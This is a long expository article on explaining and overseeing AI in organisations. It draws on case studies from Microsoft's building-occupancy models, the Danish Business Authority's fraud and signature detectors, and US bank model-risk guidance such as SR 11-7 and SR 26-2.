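"Explanation" here covers far more than telling someone why a model produced an output. Decision tracing does that, and boundary setting can tell people how the model generally behaves. Much of bias remediation, however, is quality control, and value formulation is making a business case. An executive needs a business case to approve a project, but it can be convincing even if nobody understands the model. A company that reports a strong AIX capability could therefore be good at demonstrating savings but poor at explaining individual decisions.

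The definition of explanation also changed. In 2020 it meant the ability to make people confident that an AI system would act correctly and at the right time. By 2022 it meant the ability to manage AI so that models are valuable, compliant, representative and reliable. The later definition is better because it concerns the models themselves, whereas a skilled presenter could make people confident in a bad model.

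In *Building an Artificial Intelligence Explanation Capability* (2022), a journal article on the same research, Someh, Wixom and colleagues make the stronger claim that companies must establish this capability before their AI initiatives can thrive. Interviews can show which practices teams used and why they valued them, but showing that the practices are necessary would require comparing these projects with similar ones that did without them. MIT CISR's project page, *Managing AI Scale* (2022), also reports that many of the 52 initiatives were not scaling as desired, so the sample was not simply a collection of successes to copy. This doesn't show that the practices failed, because projects stall for many reasons.

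### Microsoft's building-occupancy model

In 2015 Microsoft's Real Estate and Facilities group asked the company's internal data science unit, Enterprise Data Science, whether AI could reduce the cost of managing its offices. By 2021 the company had 190,000 employees and more than 600 office buildings. The unit helped develop a model that predicted building occupancy, and later helped adapt it for other uses. According to Someh and colleagues, the unit's staff knew from experience that co-workers would balk at AI they didn't fully understand.

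One later use was to decide when to start heating or cooling a building in the morning. Microsoft has described how this worked in the Puget Sound area around its headquarters, where it operated 115 buildings. One model used badge swipes and data from the heating and cooling system to predict when a building would be 25% full. Another used weather and equipment data to predict how long the building would take to reach a comfortable temperature. If the first model predicted 8:30 and the second 45 minutes, the system started at 7:45.

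A facilities manager can easily check the subtraction, and the occupancy model is a standard statistical forecast that also accounts for the day of the week. The heating-time model is harder to follow because it adds up the results of many small decision trees. The project team regularly used diagrams and charts to show stakeholders how the occupancy model worked. Domain experts also examined the evidence behind its predictions, and the team adapted the model's logic in response. Someh and colleagues say that this taught both sides whether and how the model was producing accurate results, but they report no test of what the stakeholders had learned. For example, the team could have asked facilities staff to predict how the model would respond to a public holiday.

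To address bias, the team relied on people who knew the buildings. When the model's results suggested that one building was vacant, the team asked stakeholders, who confirmed that a group of workers had just moved out. Feature attribution might have shown that the result was due to a lack of badge swipes, but a broken badge reader would produce the same explanation, so the team needed information from outside the model.

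The team then excluded exceptions from the training data to stop rare patterns from distorting the results. Microsoft describes a similar problem with heating. When employees worked through the night to meet a deadline, the building stayed warm, so the data contained no warm-up period. Leaving out such nights makes sense for predicting ordinary mornings, but the 2020 paper advises teams to include rare events and exceptions in training data. A half-empty building may be the most important case for someone planning office space. Whether an exception is noise depends on what the company wants to know, so a team that removes exceptions should record them and warn later users that the model hasn't learned from them.

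The most independent check came from a physical survey of one Microsoft office building, which another company had done to find out how people used the open spaces. The data scientists compared the survey with the model's results and validated part of the model. This is better evidence than stakeholders' approval because the surveyors didn't rely on the model, but it covers only one building, and the briefing gives no error rate. The comparison came about by chance, but Microsoft could check the model regularly using another of its projects, which tracks the use of office space through existing Wi-Fi equipment.

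Many of the early projects covered the main campus in Redmond, Washington. When the team turned to other regions, it found that each had its own occupancy needs and that adapting the model required new data and more training. An explanation of how the model worked in Redmond would not have shown this. Even a fixed rule, such as waiting until a building is 25% full before heating it, can fail elsewhere. A sales office whose staff are usually with customers might rarely reach that threshold, which could leave the people who do come in without heating.

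The team presented the model's value differently to different groups. Managers responsible for office space could find ways to cut costs, while the heating schedule was expected to lower bills and make employees more comfortable. Microsoft projected savings of more than $15,000 a year from three pilot buildings, or about $5,000 each. At that rate, the 43 buildings it planned to cover would save about $215,000, but it projected more than $500,000. Larger buildings might account for the difference, but Microsoft doesn't say. An executive asked to approve the expansion would need an explanation of the difference as much as an explanation of the algorithm.

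Someh and colleagues conclude that the practices helped to build stakeholders' trust over time. They didn't measure whether that trust was warranted, and the loan experiments described earlier show that it may not have been. Microsoft and the consulting firm AlixPartners also had an interest in the research, because both were patrons of the centre in July 2020 and Zutavern, one of the researchers, ran AlixPartners' AI practice. That is a reason to want evidence from people with no stake in the result, though the account may still be true.

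The case was also fairly easy. If the schedule was wrong, some employees would be cold for an hour and Microsoft would find out the same morning, so it could correct many errors by watching what happened. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant may never find out, because it doesn't see whether that person would have repaid, so it depends more heavily on checking the model's reasons.

### Explanations between experts and data scientists

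Facilities staff at Microsoft also had things to explain to the data scientists. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of exchange in three other organisations, using 15 interviews with 11 people between 2019 and 2022. An Australian state revenue agency wanted to identify people likely to fall behind on land tax. A state hospital wanted to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, among patients in its emergency waiting room. An American conglomerate wanted to check whether contractors' written policies met its safety standards, a task that involved about 80,000 new contractors a year.

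Rinta-Kahila and colleagues look for gaps in knowledge between data scientists, domain experts, the model and the reality it is meant to represent. Some of these gaps close when people explain things to each other. At the tax agency, the leader of the collections team took the data scientists through each stage of collection, from the first notice to legal action. The data scientists explained the model's inputs and limits. Staff learned that a 90% probability of debt was not enough to send a letter without human review.

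The models also revealed experts' mistaken beliefs. Hospital staff had treated a pulse above 120 as a sign of sepsis, but not a pulse of 119, and the project showed them how many other factors mattered. In a blind test at the conglomerate, an early version of the tool exposed errors by the specialist who had written the assessment criteria. The specialist at first rejected one result, then accepted it when a data scientist pointed to the relevant passage. That explanation was adequate for its purpose because the specialist could read the passage and judge whether the result was right. The finished tool highlights the few words behind each assessment, and reviewers can open the original document and override the result.

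The tax agency's explanations are more doubtful. Its system combined a neural network with a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose most important inputs are easier to identify. A data scientist said that the team combined the two results and used the forest to explain the model's answer, but the forest produces only part of that answer. Suppose the forest estimates a taxpayer's risk at 40% because of late payments, the network estimates it at 90% for other reasons, and the system averages them to 65%. An explanation based on late payments would leave out the main source of the high score. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues present the system as evidence that an organisation can make AI explainable without sacrificing performance. The evidence would be stronger if the team had tested how faithfully the explanations reflected the combined score.

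The hospital's data science lead didn't want to overwhelm clinicians with unfamiliar variables, so the team planned to add them gradually as trust grew. This is a reasonable way to teach people, as long as nobody has to act on a prediction before the explanation includes the main reasons for it.

In all three projects, people also changed what counted as the truth. The tax agency found that some apparent defaulters believed they were still on a payment plan, and that some people under 35 had probably not updated their postal addresses. It began emailing the younger group, and more of them paid on time. The payments are useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. At the conglomerate, reviewers learned from the tool, and their corrections then helped retrain it. The reviewers and the tool could agree more often because both were improving, or because the reviewers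 had adopted the tool's mistakes. The company could find out which by having specialists assess a sample of documents without seeing the tool's answers.

The hospital project revealed a simpler error. The team had planned the system around nurses regularly walking around the waiting room to look for changes in patients' condition. The official process assumed that these rounds took place, but the nurses were too busy to make them, and even a perfect explanation of the algorithm would not have helped with that.

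This research adds detail to the MIT account but doesn't independently confirm it, since Someh worked on both. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that the hospital system had completed only a pilot and that the long-term effects of all three models were unknown. They also say their findings apply mainly to organisations that can influence how their AI is developed. A company that buys a finished chatbot may have no data scientists to question and no way to change the model.

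### How project habits become company routine

Most of the project teams in the MIT study made up their methods as they went along. Someh and colleagues advise companies to find the units that already explain AI well, share what those units do, keep testing the most promising practices and adopt the best ones across the company. Microsoft's Enterprise Data Science was well placed to do this because it worked with many business units and was supposed to spread what it learned. For instance, after the lucky comparison with the physical survey, it could have required every new occupancy project to count people in a few buildings before launch.

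Testing is the hardest part, and the briefing doesn't specify what a practice has to achieve to pass. If managers judge by satisfaction, they will probably keep the most polished presentations. They would learn more by giving staff past cases, including some the model got wrong, and comparing how many errors people catch with and without the new practice. Testing on a small scale before sharing a practice widely would also be safer, because a popular method is difficult to withdraw.

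A single standard explanation is unlikely to work for every project. For *Who needs to know what, when?* (2021), Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues interviewed 30 people at another large technology company in 2019. All of them had explained AI systems for text to someone else. The audience and its questions changed as a project moved from development through a trial to everyday use. The interviewees also worried about how much to simplify and about revealing too much. The researchers didn't interview clients or end users. A routine can still require someone to identify the reader and test the explanation at each stage, while letting the team decide what form the explanation takes.

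In *Beyond the black box*, Solaimani and Long (2025) propose a more formal framework for financial firms, covering transparency, interpretability and accountability. They adapt its levels from an accounting profession's privacy model, which has five, from "ad hoc" to "optimised". At the lower levels, a firm tells users they are dealing with AI but has few written procedures. It then introduces internal impact assessments, training, a responsible AI officer and a way for people to seek redress. More advanced firms add outside audits and use tools such as SHAP and LIME systematically. The most advanced have an ethics committee and seek external accreditation.

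The framework improves on the MIT account by covering who is responsible when something goes wrong and how a person who has been harmed can get a remedy. It also breaks a large task into manageable steps, though firms needn't take them in the order given. One bank engineer told Solaimani and Long that any organisation using AI could apply SHAP or LIME, which suggests that a small lender can start testing explanations long before it has an ethics committee.

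The evidence for the framework comes from interviews with 16 academics, business professionals and engineers. The interviewees could judge whether it was sensible and complete, but the study didn't test whether firms at higher levels gave more accurate explanations or made better decisions. The levels mostly describe procedures, so a bank could reach the top with audits, committees and certificates while giving applicants reasons that don't reflect how its model produced the decision. One interviewee, who worked in personal banking, said their organisation was not yet using its models' outputs to determine outcomes for customers because it couldn't be certain that they were free of bias. Waiting would do little to raise that organisation's level on a scale based on procedures.

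## The Danish Business Authority: when a black box is acceptable

The Danish Business Authority is a government agency of about 700 people that keeps Denmark's register of companies. In 2017 it set up a Machine Learning Lab to help its staff deal with a growing volume of registrations and annual reports. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) describes two of the lab's systems. The lab rejected a neural network for the first because it would be too hard to explain, but used a neural network for the second without trying to explain it.

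### Two systems and one rule

The first system looks for fraud among newly registered companies. Some people set up a company only to cheat on value-added tax (VAT), and a 2017–18 bill in Retsinformation, Denmark's legal database, proposed using machine learning to stop such companies before they are registered. The agency's model takes data from the business register, annual reports and VAT reports, and returns a probability of fraud. A case worker then decides what to do. Because a sham company's papers can look like those of a legitimate company, the case worker needs to know why the model flagged it.

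The signature detector does a simpler job. The documents that establish a company need a signature, and a neural network examines an image of each document and returns three probabilities: that it is signed by hand, that it is signed digitally, and that it is unsigned. Nobody can usefully explain how the network arrives at them. A data scientist whom the researchers call Steven said this didn't matter because the case worker can see whether a document is signed. If a founder asks why the agency rejected it, the case worker can answer that the signature is missing, without mentioning "a variable 644 in the corner".

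Another data scientist, "Mark", gave the general principle that the harder it is for a case worker to see the right answer straight away, the more important it is for the algorithm to provide an explanation. Checking a signature takes seconds and no training, while checking a suspicion of fraud can require an investigation, which may still be inconclusive. The loan model's refusals are harder still to check, so by this rule they need even more explanation.

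### What gradient boosting can show

The fraud model uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence and combines their results into a prediction. Each new tree is fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. A person can follow one small tree but not hundreds at once. The agency's model also has many inputs. IRCAI's *Danish Business Authority (DBA) Fraud Detection*, an entry based on a European Commission dataset, describes interactions among 224 parameters.

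According to the lab's chief data scientist, "James", gradient boosting performed best when the lab compared several models. The lab could have chosen a deep neural network but considered it too complex to explain. Asatiani and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the agency usually lost little performance by choosing more transparent models.

They classify the fraud model as explainable. But a year later, *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) used gradient boosting as an example of a technique that improves a decision tree's performance but makes its behaviour far harder to explain. The two descriptions are compatible because software can rank the inputs that contributed most to a score, but this ranking is a post-hoc explanation and doesn't show how the model got from the inputs to the score. The ranking can also hide that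 two factors matter only in combination, as debt and late payments partly did in the loan example.

A ranking can still be adequate for a case worker, because it suggests where to look. If the main factor is an address that the company shares with ten failed businesses, the case worker can look up the address and the businesses. The case worker can then check several easier questions instead of one hard one. This works only if the ranking is faithful, because otherwise the case worker would look up the wrong facts. Asatiani and colleagues do not report testing whether the ranking was faithful or whether case workers made better decisions with it.

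### The six things the agency controlled

Asatiani and colleagues identify six parts of an AI system that an organisation can examine and control: its model, goals, training data, input data, output data and environment. An organisation that can't explain the model can still learn a lot about its behaviour from the other five.

The goals are the measures an organisation uses to judge a model's performance. Suppose 50 of 1,000 newly registered companies are fraudulent. With a high threshold, the model flags 40 companies, of which 30 are fraudulent, so it misses 20 frauds and wrongly flags ten honest companies. With a low threshold, it flags 200, of which 45 are fraudulent, so it misses only five frauds but wrongly flags 155 honest companies. Which threshold is better depends on how much time the staff have and how much harm a false suspicion does, so the lab chose its measures in discussion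 with case workers.

Case workers could also adjust the threshold themselves, or "mute" a model that wasn't useful. "Jason", a team leader, was surprised by how much this helped staff accept the technology. Case workers once muted a model because its output was too poor to use, and the lab took it down for retraining. But a busy team could raise a threshold to reduce its workload, letting more fraud through, so an agency that allows adjustments should record each change and the reason for it.

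The agency had people label examples by hand, with advice from subject experts, to get reliable training data. Steven described a collection of about 6,000 labelled documents, some of which the lab kept out of training for testing. Specialists confirmed that the test documents gave an accurate picture. Labels are probably more reliable for signatures than for fraud, because anyone can check a document again for a signature, but a company labelled honest may have committed fraud that nobody caught. A model trained on such fraud labels partly learns what investigators used to look for.

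The lab trained its models in batches rather than continuously on new cases. A model that learns continuously can give different outputs for the same input on different days, which makes it harder to test and explain. But a model trained in batches becomes outdated between them. "Daniel", a case worker who used the fraud model, recalled a year in which many bakeries committed fraud. Looking for bakeries later stopped making sense, because the same businesses had moved on to selling flowers or making computers. The fraud model is likely to need retraining more often, because fraudsters generally have more reason to change their behaviour than people signing documents do.

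Controlling the inputs can improve results without any change to the model. When a program that read identity documents performed badly on uploaded photographs, the lab found that rotating the images made it more reliable. Bad inputs can also cause errors in a model that is easy to explain. Asatiani and colleagues cite an Australian system that used a simple algorithm to calculate welfare debts but got them wrong because it combined two incompatible sources of data.

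The environment is the range of situations in which a system operates. A tester working for the agency's outside vendor gave the signature detector a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the detector classified the picture as a signed document. It was trained on images of documents, so its response to anything else was unpredictable. Under the NIST principles, it was operating beyond its knowledge limits. The agency added a filter that checks whether an image shows a document before the detector receives it.

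The toy animal also reveals a possible gap in how outputs are controlled. In the 2020 account, case workers check the documents that the detector judges incomplete or is unsure about. That protects founders from wrongful rejections, but an unsigned document that the detector confidently accepts could go on to the next stage unchecked. According to the 2021 article, however, a case worker always verifies a decision suggested by a model. If the 2020 account is the accurate one, the agency should also check a random sample of accepted documents.

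The agency limited the damage any one system could do by building many small models, each with a narrow task. It connected them loosely so that a fault in one would be less likely to spread. None of the models made final decisions about people or companies. A steering committee decided whether to put each prototype into use, based on the lab's demonstration that it worked and on documents such as an evaluation plan. These controls go further than the boundary setting in the MIT study because they restrict what a system can receive and do, as well as how people use its results.

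### Three conditions for using a black box

From this case, Asatiani and colleagues conclude that an organisation may use a black box if it meets three conditions. The table applies them to the signature detector and to a version of the fraud model that gives no reasons.

| Condition | Signature detector | Fraud model without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| There is minimal possibility that the system's opacity will increase hazards to people's wellbeing | Met: a wrong rejection causes a delay, and anyone who looks at the document can correct it | Not met: an honest founder could come under suspicion without anyone knowing why |
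| Using it breaks no law that requires an explanation of its workings | Probably met: the reason for a rejection is the missing signature | Uncertain: it depends on the law and on how far the case worker relies on the score |
| Its impact stays within an internal environment, and people control its output | Mostly met: people can easily check rejections, but may not see confident acceptances | Partly met: a person decides, but can't easily tell when the score is wrong |

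The real fraud model does better on the first condition because it can indicate which factors mattered. This only partly solves the problem, because the ranking doesn't show how the factors combine.

On the second condition, Jason said the agency may have to defend itself in court when it forces a company to close. Because a person always makes the decision, he believed the law required the agency to document only that person's reasoning, but the agency still wanted to be able to explain the model's contribution. Jason was giving a manager's view of the law, and a court might look more closely at how much the model's score influenced the person.

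The third condition is difficult to meet literally, because both systems affect people outside the agency. A founder whose document the agency rejects has to submit another, and one it suspects of fraud may not get a company at all. Asatiani and colleagues treat these effects as contained because a case worker stands between the model and the public. Whether the condition is met therefore depends on whether the case worker really checks the output.

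### The study's evidence and limits

The 2020 article draws on 18 interviews with 14 people between August 2018 and January 2020, along with observations and documents. The 2021 article adds three interviews and extends the period to October 2020. The researchers spoke to everyone in the lab, but to only two of the case workers who used the fraud model and to no company founders. They chose the agency for its advanced AI skills and its commitment to explaining its systems, so other agencies may do less well.

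One of the researchers, Per Rådberg Nagbøl, had worked at the agency and kept a diary of what happened there. The agency also helped to fund his doctoral research, contributing DKK 1,288,388 according to the IT University of Copenhagen. This relationship gave the team unusually good access, including to the agency's code repository, where they could verify which model each project used. But it also gave Nagbøl a reason to see the agency favourably.

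The study is good evidence of how and why the agency chose its models. It is much weaker evidence that those choices worked, because neither article reports how often the two systems were wrong or how many of their errors case workers caught.

### What happened to the systems

The agency continued to use machine learning against fraud, which made fraud prevention considerably more efficient, according to its annual report, *Årsberetning 2022* (Erhvervsstyrelsen, 2023). A case from the summer of 2023 shows how a model and staff can divide the work. According to *20 selsskaber lukket med én kontrol*, a fact sheet from the agency's parent ministry, Erhvervsministeriet, the fraud model selected a filing that named someone as a company's new director and owner. The same person soon appeared in filings for several other companies. Staff suspected that this person was lending their name to hide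 who really ran the companies, and decided to examine all later filings that named them. They rejected more than 60 filings in about two months.

The model gave staff the first lead, and they then applied a rule simple enough to explain to anyone. They didn't need to know exactly how the model had calculated its score, because the later filings gave them independent evidence.

Erhvervsministeriet's *Tal og fakta* (2024) reports almost 2,000 checks for front people in the previous year and 80% accuracy when the Business Authority suspected fraud. It is unclear whether the percentage measures the accuracy of the model or the staff. If it means that four in five suspicions were correct, one in five fell on a company that had done nothing wrong. The figure also doesn't show how many frauds the Business Authority missed. Machine learning was still among its controls in April 2026, according to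 the Danish tax agency's minutes of a meeting on fraud (Skattestyrelsen, *Referat svigsforum 23 april 2026*, 2026). The current fraud model may differ from the one in the study, and it is unclear whether the signature detector is still in use.

The agency has also developed its procedures for checking systems after launch. *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) describes the agency's strategies for dealing with models that become less accurate or more biased as the world changes. *X-RAI* (2024), a framework for managing and documenting AI systems throughout their lives, came out of a six-year collaboration between the agency and the IT University of Copenhagen. Regular evaluation matters most for the fraud model, because its mistakes are harder for case workers to notice than a missing signature.

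### Can human checking replace explanation?

In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG asked a panel of 30 experts whether they agreed that "effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." The Review's *AI Explainability* reports that 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Many argued that people who don't know why a system reached a conclusion can do little more than approve it. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank said this reduces human involvement to a rubber stamp.

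Some panellists stressed the limits of explanation. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called explanation "a fallacy" because AI systems have become so complex. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute thought that people need explanations to oversee a system well, but that strong oversight and expertise become critical when explanation isn't possible.

The panel was responding to a very general statement, and the signature detector is a counterexample to the majority's view. A case worker who can see a signature on the page can overrule the detector without knowing how it reached its answer. The majority's view is more convincing for the fraud model, because the case worker can't see the answer independently. Other people may still need explanations of the signature detector. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW pointed out that explanations help developers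 find faults. A case worker only had to see that the toy animal wasn't a document, but a developer would want to know what the network had responded to.

People may not check an output even when checking is easy. BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* describes automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, and notes that reviewers become less critical as a system seems more reliable. Careful checking also takes some of the time the system was supposed to save. If the signature detector were right about 99 of every 100 documents it marked as unsigned, a case worker with a long queue might start rejecting them without looking. BCG sells advice on such problems, but in the loan experiments described earlier, people also often followed wrong recommendations.

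Volume makes this worse, because a person who could easily check any one output may not have time to check them all. An MIT Sloan article on the paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives the example of software, which AI writes faster than people can review, so companies often release it anyway.

An organisation that relies on human checking should therefore test it. The Danish agency could add some signed documents, wrongly marked as unsigned, to the queue and count how many of these errors its staff catch. To test checks on the fraud model, it could use past cases in which the suspicion proved false. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends comparing how often people reject a system's outputs in practice with how often they did so in testing. If staff overruled 5% of the detector's decisions during testing but only 0.5% a year later, the detector might have improved, or staff might have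 stopped checking its decisions.

### The case for envelopment

Envelopment means limiting a model's data, task, outputs and surroundings so that people can use it safely without fully explaining it. The term comes from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. Factories often mark this space on the floor to keep people out. The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives the example of a dishwasher, which works well because it does a simple task inside a closed box. A humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink would face many situations it couldn't handle.

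Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, argues that opaque algorithms are acceptable when they are enveloped, which requires knowing their training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only produce legal moves, so an inexplicable move harms nobody outside the game. Robbins also argues that demanding explanations can mean losing the benefits of AI. An algorithm that identifies cancerous moles may work well because it doesn't rely on reasons people can put into words. Its users still need to know about its training data, because algorithms trained mostly on fair skin do poorly on darker skin.

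This argument is strong for systems like the signature detector, but less convincing where a narrow output has serious consequences. "Fraud" is as simple an output as a move in Go, but it can prevent someone from starting a business. Robbins lists fraud detection among the systems that are already enveloped and can remain black boxes, yet also holds that people refused a loan deserve an explanation because the refusal can harm them. A refused company registration is much more like a refused loan than a move in Go, so the Danish agency was right to want explanations for its fraud model's outputs.

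Envelopment can also fail if people change their behaviour in response to the system. Robbins discusses Cortis, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and argues that when it misses a case, the consequences are the same as if the operator had no software. That is true only if operators listen as carefully as they did before. An operator who has learned to expect an alert may be slower to recognise a cardiac arrest without one.

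Robbins acknowledges that an enveloped system may be bad at its job, and that its purpose may be wrong. Asatiani and colleagues, who applied envelopment to the Danish agency in their 2021 article, saw no discussion there of whether to rule out certain uses of a model, probably because the law already determined what each system was for. A private company would usually have to decide this for itself. It would also find a single-task system much easier to envelop than a general-purpose agent.

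Asatiani and colleagues advise against accepting a black box, even with an envelope, before making a serious effort to find an accurate model that people can interpret. The lab's approach was similar but less strict. Steven said the lab would use a black box if explainable models performed very badly and a more advanced model did better, and would then look for ways to explain it.

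## US bank guidance on validating models

At the Danish Business Authority, the lab that built a model also showed the steering committee that it worked. Large US banks usually have people who had no part in building the model look for its faults first. The main guidance on this work was SR 11-7, a letter issued on 4 April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. Neither letter requires banks to explain every decision a model makes, but somebody at the bank has to understand the model well enough to criticise it, which is hard with a black box.

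### How a bank approves a fraud model

Suppose a bank wants a neural network to score each card payment as it arrives and block the riskiest. The bank first adds the network to its inventory of models in use or development, and records what the network is for and who is responsible for it.

The bank then gives the fraud-detection network a risk rating. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the text attached to SR 26-2, distinguishes a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk comes from factors such as complexity, questionable assumptions and poor data. Materiality depends on how much of the business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. The network is complex and affects every cardholder, so it gets a high rating and a thorough review. It would get a lower rating if the bank used it only to pick old cases for staff training.

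The developers document the network's purpose, data, assumptions, tests and known weaknesses, and pass the file to the validators. In a test on 100,000 past payments, of which 200 were fraudulent, the network flags 250 payments, including 180 of the frauds, while the bank's existing system catches only 110.

A validator runs SHAP on the network's scores, and it attributes them mostly to a status code on the card. Staff change this code after a customer reports a fraud. The developers extracted their data months after the payments, so the code already reflected those reports. When a live payment arrives, nobody has reported it yet. The validator resets the code to "normal" throughout the test data, and the network now catches only 90 frauds, fewer than the existing system.

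If a vendor had supplied the network and refused to disclose its inputs, the validator would have seen the impressive results but not known where they came from. A missing explanation can stop approval at this point. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) quotes a consultant who certifies AI systems as saying that in financial services, "you would just not get the approval" without explainability.

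Instead of refusing the network, the bank could run it alongside the existing system for three months without letting it block anything, then compare its flags with the frauds that customers report. This trial would also reveal the problem, because the status code doesn't help identify fraud in new payments. But it would take longer than running SHAP and wouldn't show the developers what to fix. The bank could also approve the network with limits, such as sending payments above $5,000 to an investigator instead of blocking them automatically.

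After launch, staff monitor missed frauds, false alarms and changes in the data. A project manager at one bank told Evite and colleagues about quarterly checks for problems such as a "dip in the input data".

### Effective challenge under SR 11-7

The central idea of SR 11-7 was effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has little incentive to object to the fraud network. One who has never worked with neural networks may miss the status code. A validator who does find it has little influence if the head of the card business can ignore the report. SR 26-2 keeps the idea and sets out much the same conditions: expertise, independence and standing within the organisation.

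SR 11-7 also divided validation into three parts, which SR 26-2 retains, as Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* points out:

- Conceptual soundness: whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense for its purpose.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.
- Outcomes analysis: how the model's outputs compare with what actually happened.

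The fraud network did well on outcomes analysis but was conceptually unsound. Explanations help most with judging soundness, but they can help with monitoring too. Customers may take weeks to report fraud, so the bank finds out late that a model has become less accurate. If the main reason for blocking payments suddenly changes from the type of merchant to the time of day, the bank can investigate before the reports come in.

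SR 11-7 and most similar guidance in other countries left the need for explanations implicit, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Under SR 11-7, for example, the business staff who used a model were expected to be able to question its assumptions when its outputs made no sense, which they could hardly do without some account of how it worked. For vendors' models, the guidance allowed that banks might have to rely more on benchmarking against other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes.

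The OCC was more explicit in a 2021 handbook for its examiners. It defined explainability as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand an AI system's processes and outcomes, and told examiners to assess whether banks' risk ratings took explainability into account.

### What SR 26-2 changed

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | No asset threshold | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
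| Models | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Validators | Some independence from developers and users | Rigour matters more than where validators sit in the organisation |
| Explanation | Implicit | "Interpretability measures" are one way to assess soundness |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Legal force | Guidance | Guidance, with an explicit statement that examiners will not criticise non-compliance |

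A fraud model at a bank with $10 billion in assets now normally falls outside the guidance, unless the bank has unusually many or complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking. This makes sense if the main concern is financial stability, but less sense for a customer whose card stops working, because the harm is the same whatever the bank's size.

Larger banks adapt their checks to each model's risk, and two banks may reasonably treat similar models differently. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use the model before validation if it informs the people affected about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use. A sudden wave of a new kind of fraud might justify such early use.

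The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. In August, the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a joint final rule on such practices, and the OCC said it wanted to focus supervision on the most significant risks. If the fraud network wrongly froze thousands of accounts, supervisors could still intervene, but they would need a stronger reason than a missing validation report. This could also weaken validators inside the bank, because a validator who wants to delay a profitable model can't tell the head of cards that examiners will criticise the bank for departing from the guidance.

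The agencies write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be less practical for some models than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". These alternatives suit a neural network, which isn't built on a theory of fraud that a validator could evaluate. But they can give very different results. If the validator had benchmarked the fraud network against another model trained on the same data, both would have relied on the status code, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The agencies also don't specify which interpretability measures to use or how to check that those measures are faithful.

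The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, withdrew the 2021 handbook, including its instruction about explainability and risk ratings. A neural network will probably still get a high risk rating because SR 26-2 treats complexity as a source of inherent risk. A simple formula that a vendor keeps secret might get a lower rating, even though the bank's staff can't understand how it works either.

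### Generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank has to use its own risk management to choose controls for them.

In a single fraud case, the guidance covers the network that scores the payment but not a language model that turns the SHAP values into a paragraph for the investigator. The investigator may read only that paragraph. If it attributes the score to a foreign merchant when the main cause was the cardholder's spending pattern, the investigator will check the wrong thing. One person whom Evite and colleagues interviewed described using language models to make Shapley values "more humanly understandable". Another warned that such an explanation may have little to do with the actual input, and stressed the need for constant manual checking.

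In April 2026 the agencies said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They do not appear to have published it by early December.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had nonetheless begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

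The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for federal examiners, followed on 4 November. The title is the agency's new name for AI, adopted after an executive order, and does not refer to a more powerful kind of system. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to ordinary models, and suggests matching controls to the harm a system could do rather than to its technical sophistication. For instance, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

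*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when rating a system's risk, and notes that the framework creates no new requirements. OCC examiners therefore have a document that links explainability to risk ratings for a bank's chatbot, but they no longer have the one that did this for neural networks that block card payments.

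*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, advises banks to build their programmes "around the risk, not the footnote". In the fraud case, a bank following this advice would validate the network and the language model together, by checking whether investigators who read the generated paragraphs reach the right decisions.

### The BIS paper's case for flexible requirements

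Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that regulators may need to accept less explainability in return for better performance, because existing requirements are difficult to meet. A bank can't tell a regulator exactly how a deep neural network reached an output, they say, because nobody can conclusively attribute the output to particular combinations of inputs. They were writing before SR 26-2 and give their own views rather than the BIS's.

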